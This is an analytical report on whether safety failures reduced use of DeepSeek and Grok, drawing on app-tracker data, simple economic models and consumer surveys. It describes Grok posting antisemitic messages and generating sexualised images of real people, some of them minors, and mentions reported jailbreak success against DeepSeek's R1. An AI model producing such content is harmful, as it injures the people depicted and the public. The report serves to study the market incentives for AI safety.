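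DeepSeek has a large audience in China but does not lead the market. According to ifeng's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026), DeepSeek had 130 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, compared with 382 million for ByteDance's Doubao and 167 million for Alibaba's Qwen. TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) reported that 499 million people used apps built around AI in May, 85.4% more than a year earlier. About a quarter of them used DeepSeek, though many must have used Doubao as well, since the two apps' users add up to more than the total.

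In September 2026, the average DeepSeek user in China opened the app 65.9 times and spent 136.7 minutes in it, the longest of any AI app that QuestMobile listed, according to JRJ's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位* (2026). Doubao's users opened their app more often, 72 times, but spent slightly less time in it. Qwen's users opened theirs fewer than 20 times. Time spent in DeepSeek had risen 9.5% since June, while time in Doubao had fallen 7.8%.

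DeepSeek's adoption among Chinese consumers has clearly lasted. The QuestMobile figures do not go back to early 2025, so they cannot show whether it has more users in China now than at its first peak. This continued use is weak evidence about how safeguards affect adoption, because most people in China choose among Chinese products, as ChatGPT is not available there, and they use DeepSeek's app with its filter in place.

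### Developers

No single measure covers all the ways developers can use DeepSeek's models, one of which is to download the model files. NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had increased by nearly 1,000% since January. DeepSeek's website lost visitors over roughly the same months, so anyone who looked only at web traffic would have concluded that interest was fading.

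Download counts are a poor measure of how much people use a model. A company may download R1 once and serve a million customers with it, or an automated system may fetch the same files every day for testing. Some people download a model and never run it. Nobody, including DeepSeek, knows how many copies of R1 are still in use.

Another way is to pay for access to a model that someone else runs, through a marketplace such as OpenRouter. A developer connects software to OpenRouter once and can then switch between many companies' models with little work. Its customers are therefore people who want to compare models or change them often, and they are more likely than most buyers to move to a cheaper one. Not all of them are businesses using models for serious work. *State of AI*, a16z's summary of a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through the platform, described roleplay as dominant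 across models.

OpenRouter ranks models each week by the number of tokens they process. In the week ending 25 October 2026, DeepSeek's models topped the ranking for the third week in a row, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), with the newly released V4.1-Flash-1017 in first place. That model's lead then grew.

| Week ending | Tokens on OpenRouter | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | Its share |
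|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2026 | 188 trillion | 33.6 trillion | 18% |
| 1 November | 194 trillion | 48.1 trillion | 25% |
| 22 November | 210 trillion | 65 trillion | 31% |
| 29 November | 252 trillion | 100 trillion | 40% |

*DeepSeek，刷新纪录* (Liu, 2026) reported that in the last of these weeks the model processed more tokens than the other nine models in the top ten combined. A year earlier, in the week of 1 December 2025, none of the top nine models was Chinese, and the whole platform processed only 6.18 trillion tokens.

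Some of this growth came from developers who already used DeepSeek. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* explained that the new version took over an older version's connection, so developers moved to it without changing their code. In the week ending 1 November, token use rose 43% for the new version but only 22% for the two versions combined. The four DeepSeek models in the top 20 together accounted for 35.9% of the platform's tokens that week.

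Yicai Global pointed out that OpenRouter's ranking leaves out use through the model companies' own APIs, cloud platforms, privately run copies and consumer apps. Large businesses often buy through those channels, so a model can lead the ranking without being a standard choice among them.

Token counts also don't measure spending, and DeepSeek's models are cheap. In *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (2026), Liu compared what OpenRouter's customers spent on each model in one of the largest categories, writing code to a specification. Claude Opus 5.5, from the safety leader Anthropic, took 22% of that spending. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 came sixth with 5.2%, although it was processing nearly a third of the platform's tokens.

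DeepSeek's own platform is much larger than its business on OpenRouter. In August 2026 DeepSeek released Harness, free software that lets a model work as an agent on long tasks. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026) reported that Harness averaged 1.54 million daily users in the week ending 4 November, up from 271,000 five weeks earlier. The figure comes from DeepSeek and, as Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026) noted, counts people who connect to the company's own servers, so it excludes anyone who runs Harness with a model hosted elsewhere.

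Those users consumed about 92 trillion tokens a day, more than three times as many as all OpenRouter users combined. That is 60 million tokens per person per day, or roughly 45 million words, which is more than anyone reads or writes. Agents use so many tokens because they reread the same files and instructions at each step of a task, so a modest number of people can produce a very large token count.

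DeepSeek was more successful among developers in late 2026 than at any time in 2025, but they were mostly using V4.1, a much newer model than R1. The company kept their interest by releasing better models, so its success in 2026 does not show that developers remained content with R1 and its weak resistance to jailbreaks.

### Did safety reports change how many people used it?

The best-known jailbreak results could not have caused the first drop in visits to DeepSeek's website, which began on 29 January 2025, two days before researchers reported that every jailbreak they had tried on R1 had worked. February, when those results were in the news, was DeepSeek's best month on both the web and mobile.

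The longer decline between February and August fits the idea of a safety penalty better, since more bad results came out in that period, including an academic study in April. But the decline could also have other causes. Some governments restricted DeepSeek, and OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT in March, which Wang and Siler-Evans found significantly increased ChatGPT's traffic. They also tested whether price, language support or diplomacy explained which countries' models people used, and concluded that none of them explained much, but they did not test safety. They guessed that DeepSeek gained users once its performance came close enough to that of the American models, and left open what decides people's choices after that.

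Developers seemed even less deterred. Downloads of DeepSeek's model files multiplied between January and September 2025, while several groups were publishing evidence that R1 could easily be misused. NIST reported the growth in downloads and the models' security failings in the same announcement.

Two months after that announcement, no DeepSeek model was among the top nine on OpenRouter, but this is thin evidence that the announcement had an effect. The ranking lists individual models, so a company whose customers are spread over several versions can drop out of it without losing business. The other Chinese models that NIST had not tested were also missing from that week's list. If the announcement did drive developers away, they had returned or been replaced by October 2026, a few months after DeepSeek received an F in the AI Safety Index.

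If jailbreak reports had driven many users away from DeepSeek, app trackers would probably have detected it. When OpenAI made an agreement with the US Defense Department in early 2026, ChatGPT uninstalls peaked at about three times the average rate, according to Huang, and many of those users seem to have switched to Claude. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. The 2025 figures show no comparable exodus from DeepSeek after a jailbreak report.

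A small penalty is much harder to rule out. DeepSeek's daily visits fell by almost 15 million in the two days after their peak, before the best-known jailbreak results came out. With swings that large, the loss of one user in 20 over safety would not show up in monthly totals. DeepSeek kept a large business and then expanded it among developers, which is evidence against the strong version of the customer theory. The weaker claim that better safety would have won it somewhat more users remains untested.

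## Did Grok lose users after its safety failures?

There is no sign that Grok lost users over either of its two best-known safety failures. In July 2025 it published a series of antisemitic posts, and in late December it began producing large numbers of sexualised images of real people, some of them minors. During the image scandal, Grok's share of US chatbot users grew more than three times as fast as before. Downloads then fell sharply, but by that time xAI had put its image tools behind a paywall and rivals were growing quickly, so the fall is weak evidence that the scandal drove users away.

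### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company deleted the posts, removed the instruction and apologised on 12 July. It blamed a software update, live for about 16 hours, that had made the account echo extremist posts by X users. Ten months later, Gizmodo still used the nickname in a headline about SpaceX's plan to sell shares to the public.

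The best usage figures for that summer are quarterly. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* tracks churn, the proportion of an app's users who stop using it in a given period. Grok's US churn fell steadily from 45% in the second quarter of 2025 to 36% in the first quarter of 2026, so a smaller proportion of its American users left in July to September, the quarter of the antisemitic posts, than in the three months before.

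The fall in churn makes a mass departure very unlikely, but some users may still have left because of the posts. Grok's separate app was only a few months old, and a young app usually keeps more of its users over time because curious visitors leave early, so churn might have fallen further without the posts. xAI also released Grok 4 the day after them, and new models tend to attract new users and bring back old ones, according to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month*. And because the posts appeared on X, people who used only the app may not have noticed them.

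### The sexualised images

From late December 2025, X users tagged Grok's account under photographs of people and asked it to undress them. Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, analysed the images the account posted over 24 hours in early January. She counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 in a day, not counting images made privately in the app. Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google’s app store rankings* reported that Oh also found 85% of Grok's images were sexualised.

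xAI restricted the tool in stages:

- By 9 January 2026, it had limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Victims and lawmakers called this insulting and ineffective, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Molla noted that the company left Grok's own app and website largely untouched.
- In mid-January, X announced further curbs. These stopped Grok's account from posting such images, but Reuters found in February that the chatbot still made them on request.
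- In March, xAI ended free access to Grok Imagine, its image generator, and in April it cut back other features for free users, according to the news site JFeed.

Two of these steps mainly changed who had to pay. Musk also still treated sexual content as a selling point. PC Gamer reported that he said in March, "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine."

Users had more reason to leave Grok over the July posts than over the image tool. Few people want a chatbot that praises Hitler, so most users would have seen the posts as a defect. The image tool did what its users asked, and it harmed the people in the photographs. It gave users who wanted such images no reason to leave, and other users would have had to leave because of harm to strangers.

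### How large was the jump in January 2026?

Apptopia, which estimates how many people use each app, found that Grok had 1.6% of daily US users of chatbot apps in January 2025, 12.0% in December and 15.2% in January 2026. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini*, pointed out that the last increase coincided with the news about the images. To judge whether it was unusual, compare it with the average monthly gain over the previous 11 months:

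(12.0 − 1.6) ÷ 11 ≈ 0.95 percentage points a month

15.2 − 12.0 = 3.2 percentage points in January

If Grok had continued at its earlier average, it would have reached about 12.95% in January. It actually reached about 15.2%, and the difference of about 2.25 points represents roughly one in seven of its daily American users that month.

This estimate assumes that Grok's share had been growing by the same number of points each month. If growth had already sped up by the autumn, January's growth would be less remarkable, but Apptopia's other figures show little sign of that. Worldwide daily use of Grok grew 29% in the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 9% a month. Applied to a 12% share, that would add about one point a month if the use of other chatbots did not change. This comparison is rough because it applies a worldwide growth rate to an American share, but the result is nearly the same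 as the estimate's trend.

The December figure also includes the scandal's first days, so the true jump may have been slightly larger.

Other published figures for Grok's share are higher. The Financial Express' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026), a Reuters report that also cited Apptopia, put it at 14% in December and 17.8% in January. The difference is almost certainly because Reuters's figures cover only the three largest chatbots. Its January shares for ChatGPT (52.9%), Gemini (29.4%) and Grok add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Apptopia's own summary, *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), gave ChatGPT 45.3% and Gemini 25.2% of the whole market. With Grok's 15.2%, the three total 85.7%, and Grok's share of that total is 17.7%. Comparing December's whole-market share with January's three-chatbot share would wrongly suggest that Grok gained nearly six points in a month.

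Grok grew more over the year than its market share did, because the whole market was growing. Blacker reported that the market for chatbot apps grew 152% between January 2025 and January 2026. If Apptopia measured that growth in daily users, Grok had about 24 times as many daily users in January 2026 as a year earlier, although it started from almost nothing. Nolan (2026) noted in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that these figures leave out use through APIs.

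Daily downloads of Grok also rose, from around 500,000 in late December to close to 1 million in early January, according to Kantrowitz. Molla reported that the app climbed from 44th place in Apple's App Store on the day after Christmas to fourth, and from 62nd to 13th on Google Play. At the time, three US senators were asking Apple and Google to remove it.

### The fall between January and April

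The Wall Street Journal reported that after the surge, monthly Grok downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, based on estimates from the app tracker AppMagic. Social Media Today, writing about the Journal's report, linked the fall to xAI restricting some functions to paying users. Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reported that use of the app and website also fell, based on Similarweb estimates.

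SpaceX's own figures seem to conflict with this. In its *S-1/A*, an amended application to sell shares, SpaceX reported strong growth in the number of people using Grok's AI features between December and March.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of daily US app users (Apptopia) | 12.0% in December | 15.2% in January | +3.2 points |
| Monthly downloads (AppMagic) | Over 20 million in January | About 8.3 million in April | Down nearly 60% |
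| Daily app users worldwide (Similarweb) | 13.9 million in March | 12.2 million in April | −12.5% |
| Daily website visits worldwide (Similarweb) | 10.5 million in March | 9.3 million in April | −11% |
| Monthly users of Grok's AI features, including on X (SpaceX) | 89 million on 31 December | 117 million on 31 March | +31% |

These figures can all be right because they measure different things at different times. Downloads count new arrivals, so they can fall while the number of users grows. SpaceX counts anyone with an X or Grok account who used Grok's features at least once in the 30 days before the date given, so its total includes people who never installed the app. Its later figure is for 31 March, just before the decline Similarweb recorded in April.

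X's growth explains only a small part of the increase in Grok users that SpaceX reported. X and Grok together had about 520 million monthly users in December and 550 million in March. If the proportion using Grok had stayed at 17%, the number of Grok users would have risen from 89 million to about 94 million. Instead, the proportion rose to 21%.

SpaceX calls its figures estimates, and it published them while trying to sell shares. But independent data for those months also show growth. Apptopia found that worldwide daily use of Grok's app was 56% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, so the users who arrived around the time of the scandal did not all leave within weeks.

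By April, Grok's downloads had fallen below their level before the scandal. AppMagic's figure works out to about 280,000 a day, compared with Apptopia's 500,000 a day in late December. The two firms' methods differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that fading curiosity doesn't fully explain the decline.

The paywall is one likely cause of Grok's decline, and competition is another. According to Similarweb, Claude's daily app users grew from 16 million to 23 million between March and April, and Gemini's from 12.4 million to 14.8 million. Grok fell from second among chatbot apps in January to fifth by April, behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Quality may also have mattered. Cory Johnson, a market strategist quoted in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), said that SpaceX had computing capacity to rent out because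 Grok had not impressed in a fiercely competitive market. Musk admitted in March that xAI "was not built right first time around".

Government action may have caused some of the drop in downloads. Satter, Wang and Dastin report that SpaceX told investors it could lose access to certain markets because of regulatory inquiries, and that this had happened before. When a country blocks Grok, even people there who aren't worried about its safety stop downloading it.

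This sequence is hard to explain as a delayed customer backlash. Coverage of the images was heaviest in January, when downloads peaked, and daily use was higher that quarter than the one before. The fall in use that Similarweb recorded came three months later, just after xAI started charging for a popular feature. Even so, Grok had 83.5% more daily app users in April 2026 than in April 2025.

The scandal may still have caused xAI to lose users indirectly, if the outcry led it to restrict Grok's image tools and the restrictions drove people away. But in that case the pressure came from politicians, regulators and the press, and customers left because of the restrictions. This is close to the opposite of what the customer version of the race to the top predicts. Social Media Today pointed out that the paywall also suited xAI's effort to earn more from a project that was reportedly burning through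 up to $1 billion a month, so the outcry may not have been the main reason for it.

The app trackers agree much more on whether Grok's usage rose or fell than on how large it is. Grok was a third as large as ChatGPT in the United States according to Apptopia's January shares, but one-twentieth as large worldwide according to Similarweb's April figures. The differences in region and month could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Changes over time in one firm's data are more reliable than comparisons between different firms' figures.

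### Paying customers and late 2026

Grok's paying customers are a small minority of its users. Social Media Today, citing SpaceX's filing, reported that about 1.9 million people subscribed to a SuperGrok plan and 4.4 million to X Premium or Premium+ as of 31 March 2026. X's paid plans include some access to Grok, but many people buy them for other reasons. The SuperGrok subscribers alone equal about 1.6% of the 117 million people who used Grok's AI features that month.

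Revenue kept growing when downloads fell. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reported that subscription revenue from Grok and X rose by $365 million in 2025 and by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026. The quarterly increase was nearly double the 2025 average of about $91 million. Subscriptions grew again in the second quarter, according to ICT Business. Charging for image generation may have reduced Grok's audience while raising its income.

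SpaceX has since found paying customers for a newer product, Grok Bot, an agent that can browse websites, draft emails and process invoices. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that SpaceX launched the agent in August and that it had 800,000 paid weekly users by early October, double the September number. The company said businesses were the fastest-growing group. Musk said Grok Bot had grown faster than any other product he had seen, but later wrote that the cost of serving it was "unsustainably high relative to revenue".

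SpaceX's total AI revenue is a poor measure of demand for Grok. It rose from $813 million to $7.56 billion in a year, but much of the growth came from renting data centres to Anthropic and Google.

The chatbot has done less well than the agent. Sensor Tower estimated that it had less than 5% of monthly users worldwide at the end of May. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reported on 7 December that its growth had largely stalled. A chatbot that stops growing loses share because the market is expanding. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) estimated that use of six chatbots grew 37% in the year to September.

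### Did users not care, did the images attract them, or was it publicity?

Indifference to the scandal would explain why existing users stayed. Grok's American churn was lower in the first quarter of 2026 than in any of the previous three quarters, although millions of people must have heard about the images. But indifference alone cannot explain why growth accelerated. If the scandal had made no difference, Grok's share would have followed its earlier trend and reached about 13% in January.

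As with DeepSeek, the total could hide some users who left over the safety failures. If one in 20 of Grok's American users had done so, it would have lost about 0.6 points of market share, and new users would have had to add 3.8 points instead of 3.2 to produce the same result.

The unsafe feature may have drawn people in, since downloads doubled while the images were spreading and fell after xAI limited the tools. X also began charging for image generation in January, which gave people a new reason to install the app, where the tool remained free. xAI had courted people interested in sexual content before. Kantrowitz described an animated companion in Grok that would engage users in sexual fantasies, and reported that 82% of Grok's weekly American users over the previous six months were men.

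The figure for men is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the six months came before the scandal, and Apptopia says the proportion of men had been falling. Claude has no such reputation, yet 77.8% of its users were male.

A free image generator can also be popular without being unsafe. Gemini was growing in the same period, when Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, went viral. An xAI executive told staff in February that Grok had produced 6 billion images in 30 days, six times the figure Google had reported for one of its image tools. These totals include harmless images, such as landscapes and advertisements, as well as pictures of undressed strangers. If most new users came for harmless images, they would have left when xAI started charging, as would those who came for harmful ones.

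Image counts over time might show whether the lack of safeguards attracted much of the use, but the published totals are too coarse. SpaceX reported an average of about 10 billion images a month for the first quarter. If the executive's 6 billion is right and both figures count the same thing, output in the rest of the quarter must have averaged about 12 billion a month. The extra images could date from the height of the scandal in early January, which would suggest that the lack of safeguards did attract much of the use, or from late February and March, after X had added safeguards, which would suggest that it did not.

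Seasonal demand explains little of the jump in Grok's downloads. January is a good month for apps in general, and ChatGPT had its biggest month ever, with 56 million downloads. But combined downloads of the ten most downloaded apps rose only 6% from December, according to Appfigures, while Grok's daily downloads roughly doubled. A seasonal rise that lifted all chatbots by the same proportion would also leave Grok's share unchanged. Season could explain the jump only if people who try a chatbot after Christmas were unusually likely to choose Grok.

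Publicity is a more likely explanation. For weeks, the news covered Grok's ability to alter photographs, and some people probably installed it out of curiosity, with no wish to undress anyone. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, suspected that promotion on X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. Apptopia's data support this in part. The share of X's American users who also used Grok rose from 2% to 5% over three quarters. But fewer than 1% of sessions on X led directly to a session on Grok, and the share of Grok users who also used X fell from 63% to 46%. Promotion on X probably contributed to the long rise, but it does not explain well why January differed so much from the months before.

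The most plausible account combines these explanations. Most existing users did not mind the failures enough to leave, while notoriety and a free image tool with few limits attracted more new users than usual. It is unknown how many came for the harmful images. If most came because of the publicity, the bad news attracted more people than it repelled, so users still did not punish xAI on any scale that mattered. If most came for the images, xAI gained users because it lacked a safeguard, and a rival that matched Anthropic's practices would have given up those users.

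xAI could separate the explanations with data it already has. The most useful would be:

- what January's new users did in their first week, and in particular how many uploaded a photograph of a real person and asked for a sexualised version
- how many of those people were still using Grok in May, compared with new users who had only chatted
- daily account deletions and uninstalls from mid-December to February, which would reveal departures that the arrivals concealed
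- exit surveys asking people who left whether the images, the price or a better rival was the reason

In mid-January X tightened its safeguards for images of real people, and in March xAI changed the price of image generation. Daily figures for use of the image tool on X and in the app would show how people responded to each change. If paying users on X used the tool much less after the January change, with no similar drop in the app, that would be strong evidence that they had been paying for what the safeguards blocked.

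## What else could explain these successes?

DeepSeek and Grok had strong attractions unrelated to safety, so their growth does not show that customers ignore it. DeepSeek gave away a capable model and made headlines around the world, and Grok had the backing of a social network and billions of dollars. The best recent experiments suggest that consumers would pay for privacy, but did not test whether they would pay for safeguards against misuse.

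### DeepSeek's price, openness and publicity

DeepSeek (2025) said R1 matched OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, and charged developers $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. The model's design helped keep the price down. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* explains that R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them at a time.

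Wang and Siler-Evans estimate that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as their American rivals. At those prices, a developer who spends $100,000 a month on an American model would save at least $75,000 a month by switching to a Chinese one. Safety concerns would prevent the switch only if they outweighed those savings.

Most chatbot users never see these prices because they use free versions. DeepSeek offered them a free reasoning model at a time when OpenAI limited o1 to paying subscribers.

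Publicity probably explains much of the spike in late January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but daily visits to its website grew sixfold between 25 and 28 January. Neither the model nor its price changed in those days, but news coverage increased as DeepSeek's rise unsettled stock markets. TechRadar suggested that many visitors came out of curiosity and found no reason to return, and that Western distrust of Chinese technology had held DeepSeek back. That distrust is also a confounder, because we can't tell from the figures whether users left over DeepSeek's nationality or its safeguards.

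Open weights attracted businesses and developers. DeepSeek's licence let anyone use R1 commercially and train other models on its answers. The appeal of open weights is hard to separate from weak safety, because DeepSeek cannot enforce safeguards on a model that its customers fully control.

Developers could also try R1 with little commitment. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses data from the OpenRouter marketplace to show that new models gain users rapidly before their usage levels off within weeks, and that apps often use several models at once. A developer could therefore use R1 for only some of an app's work.

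Competition also seems to explain why DeepSeek later lost share on OpenRouter. According to a16z, R1 and V3 together processed more than half of the tokens that went to open-weight models there until mid-2025. Then Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and others released strong models, and by the end of the year no open-weight model had more than a quarter of those tokens. R1's safeguards were no weaker than before, but developers had more good models to choose from.

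### Grok's distribution, money and permissiveness

In its share prospectus, SpaceX calls X "a foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI assistant users, ChatGPT's users rated its interface and its fit with their work as more important reasons for choosing it than better answers. Grok's place inside X gives it a similar advantage by making it easy to reach, although Apptopia found that few sessions on X led directly to a Grok session.

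Grok also had an owner willing to lose a lot of money. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported that SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX also made $7.72 billion of capital investments in AI that quarter. SpaceX says the segment also includes X and the data centres, so Grok did not cause all of these losses. But a company that can absorb losses this large can also withstand losing some customers over safety.

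Much of the money went into computing power, which helped make Grok more capable. SpaceX says Grok reached the top level on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-written science questions, within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers had reported. This is the company's own claim, but developers' choices also suggest that Grok had become competitive. In late 2025, a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1 processed more tokens than any other reasoning model on OpenRouter. a16z, which left out the period when the model was free, credited competitive pricing and an aggressive rollout. Developers on OpenRouter don't need X to find a model, and a coding model's appeal has little to do with sexual images.

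Permissive content differs from the other attractions because weaker limits are part of what xAI sells. PC Gamer quotes SpaceX's filing on a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode, which the company designed to be "less reserved". Kantrowitz cites a Washington Post report that xAI staff signed waivers about the disturbing material they would see, then reviewed users' sexual conversations with Grok and trained it to handle them. OpenAI also expected demand for permissive content, and in February 2026 it was planning an "Adult Mode" for ChatGPT.

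A company can be permissive without being unsafe, for example by letting adults have explicit conversations but blocking sexualised pictures of real people. xAI failed to block such pictures, which has been expensive in ways that market share does not reflect. SpaceX has reserved more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026).

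DeepSeek may have benefited from permissiveness too. Roleplay made up about half of the use of open-weight models on OpenRouter, and a16z thought their lighter content filters were one reason. But roleplay was only about a third of the use of Chinese open-weight models, less than programming and technology combined.

### How a careless product can win and still lose sales

A simple model shows why a large market share reveals little about how much buyers care about safety. Suppose that everyone chooses between a cheap, careless product and an expensive, careful one. Let *d* be the careless product's net advantage, which is everything buyers like better about it minus everything they like less. A standard formula in economics, the logit, then gives its market share:

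share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

When *d* is zero, the two products split the market equally. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from data on DeepSeek or Grok.

| Situation of the careless product | *d* | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| Price advantage of 1.5, and buyers ignore safety | 1.5 | 81.8% |
| Price advantage of 1.5, with a safety penalty of 0.5 | 1.0 | 73.1% |
| It becomes as safe as its rival, which uses up 0.3 of its price advantage | 1.2 | 76.9% |
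| It becomes as safe as its rival, which uses up 0.7 of its price advantage | 0.8 | 69.0% |

With the penalty, the careless product still wins nearly three quarters of the market. But its carelessness reduces its share by 8.7 percentage points, more than one in ten of the customers it would otherwise have had. An observer who saw only the 73.1% share could not detect this loss, because a price advantage of 1.0 with no penalty gives exactly the same share.

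In the last two rows, the company gains customers by improving safety if doing so is cheap, even though it was already winning, and loses them if it is expensive, even though buyers care about safety. The race to the top therefore depends on the cost of safety as well as on what buyers think of it.

The analysis of Grok needs one more adjustment, because some people dislike weak limits and others want them. Suppose half of buyers apply a penalty of 0.5 and the other half a bonus of 0.5. The careless product then wins 73.1% of the first half and 88.1% of the second, or 80.6% overall. That is only 1.2 points below its share if no buyer cared about safety either way, so the total can barely change even when buyers have strong and opposing preferences.

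The model is also limited to people who use one product, and many use several. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. About a fifth had used Grok in the past month, but only 1.8% used it for most of their tasks. For DeepSeek the figures were 9.7% and 0.6%. Most of these people had another main assistant, and they may accept weaknesses in an occasional tool that they would not accept in their main one.

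### How far should two cases change an opinion?

Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that buyers weigh safety heavily and that they weigh it little. Suppose that two successes like DeepSeek's and Grok's would have a probability of 0.9 if buyers weigh safety little, and of 0.5 if they weigh it heavily. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that buyers weigh safety little, now that both products have succeeded:

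(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.70 ≈ 64%

These probabilities are also illustrative. The change from 50% to 64% is real but modest, because the confounders make success fairly likely even among buyers who care about safety. If DeepSeek and Grok had been expensive, obscure and mediocre, the probability of their success among such buyers might have been only 0.1, and the updated probability would have been 90%.

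People discuss DeepSeek and Grok because they succeeded, so even 64% is probably too high. Suppose there were 20 careless products, each with a 30% chance of success if buyers weigh safety little and a 15% chance if they weigh it heavily. The probability that at least two succeed is then about 99% in the first case and 82% in the second. Someone who hears only that two careless products succeeded should raise their probability that buyers weigh safety little from 50% to about 55%, even though heavy concern about safety halves each product's chance of success in this example.

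To correct for this, we can look for careless products that failed and careful ones that grew. Mistral may be a careless developer that has had less success. It came last in the 2026 AI Safety Index, below DeepSeek, and none of the eight assistants in Zou's survey is Mistral's. Between November 2024 and November 2025, its open-weight models processed about a fifth as many tokens on OpenRouter as DeepSeek's, by a16z's count.

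Grok had few users at the start of 2025, even though xAI had published no system cards for its early models. Its share of American chatbot users grew nearly tenfold over the next year, when its safety practices were, if anything, better documented. Weak safety therefore cannot explain this growth.

Careful companies have also grown. The three developers with the highest grades in the AI Safety Index (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) also make the assistants with the three largest shares in Sensor Tower's figures for May 2026. Concluding from these companies that safety increases sales would be as hasty as concluding the opposite from DeepSeek and Grok. Rich companies can afford more testing and have more to lose from a scandal, so their success may be a cause of their caution.

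A fair comparison would cover every model released in a given year. Researchers would grade each developer's safety practices at launch, then compare usage a year later among models of similar price and ability. Information on the failures would be the hardest to find, because testers and journalists rarely examine products that few people use.

### Would consumers pay for safer AI?

To estimate what certain features are worth to people, Zou asked each of the 1,999 users to choose six times between imaginary assistant plans that differed in price and features. On average, they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices, more than any other factor.

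The $11.20 shows that users can place substantial value on a protection, but that protection was privacy, which benefits the person paying for it. Zou did not test what users would pay to stop a model from helping a stranger build a weapon, which would mostly protect other people.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of ethical principles, including one that covers safety and preventing harm. In the study, 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia chose between pairs of AI systems for medicine, banking or education. Privacy ranked first, followed by fairness and transparency. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

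Even the preference for privacy was mild. With the published estimate for privacy (0.2258), the formula above gives a system that offers it a share of about 56%, against 44% for an otherwise identical system that offers solidarity, one of the two least valued principles. The choices also did not involve a price, so they cannot show what anyone would give up for a safer system.

Price has a large effect when experiments do include it. Ash, Capozza and Galletta, in *Demand for Conversational AI*, tested interest in five uses of chatbots among 1,989 Americans. Making the service free raised interest sharply, and privacy also mattered. Respondents thought other people were more interested than they themselves were, especially in the least popular uses, such as romance. They may have understated their own interest out of embarrassment, in which case surveys will underestimate demand for products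 like Grok's animated companion.

Safeguards can also make a product less pleasant to use. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate 3,840 chatbot responses. Each participant played a user with an innocent motive for some requests and a malicious one for others. Participants preferred full answers in both cases, but a vague partial answer caused less than half as much annoyance and other negative feeling as a flat refusal. Because the motives were assigned and some topics were as mild as classic jokes, the result may not apply to people with dangerous aims. It is more informative about ordinary users who trigger a filter by accident.

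Explaining a refusal helps somewhat. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations raised average satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. People who received explanations were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who met no refusals.

Customers notice refusals much more easily than resistance to jailbreaks, so they may experience safety mainly as a nuisance. But a safer model does not have to refuse more. In DeepSeek's own tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safer than unfiltered R1 and refused less often.

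Trust in a company may also attract users. Zou asked users which companies they trusted most. Of 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher, but Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users and ChatGPT for 58%. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Either using Claude creates trust or people who already trust it are more likely to use it, and a single survey cannot show which. Either way, Anthropic's reputation for safety has had limited effect on people who use something else.

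### What people do

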